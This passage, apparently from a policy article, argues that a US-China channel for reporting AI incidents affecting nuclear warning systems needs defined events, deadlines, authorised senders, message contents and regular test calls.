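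Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but competition over AI makes aggressive joint action very difficult. As Scott Bessent described it, the understanding from the November meeting in Shenzhen added a principle about human involvement but no procedure. Public accounts of the two summits leave open what counts as an incident, who must report it and how quickly, and whether the channel covers nuclear warning.

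A channel also works only if both sides answer. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. To be useful for nuclear risks, the new arrangement would need at least these details:

- **Events:** any AI or data fault that changes the alert level of nuclear forces, or that puts test data into a live warning system.
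- **Deadline:** a first message within, say, 15 minutes of discovery, even if nobody knows the cause yet.
- **Senders:** duty officers at named command centres, with standing permission to send a notice without waiting for political approval.
- **Contents:** what the other side may see, which forces are standing down, and when the next message will come.
- **Practice:** regular unannounced test calls, with a record of how long each side took to answer.

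None of this would require either country to reveal its software or prove that a person makes its decisions. The record of test calls would give each government a small piece of evidence that it had collected itself. The Senate committee has asked the Pentagon for a briefing on its efforts to reduce nuclear and space risks with Russia and China, and members could use the briefing to ask which of these details exist.
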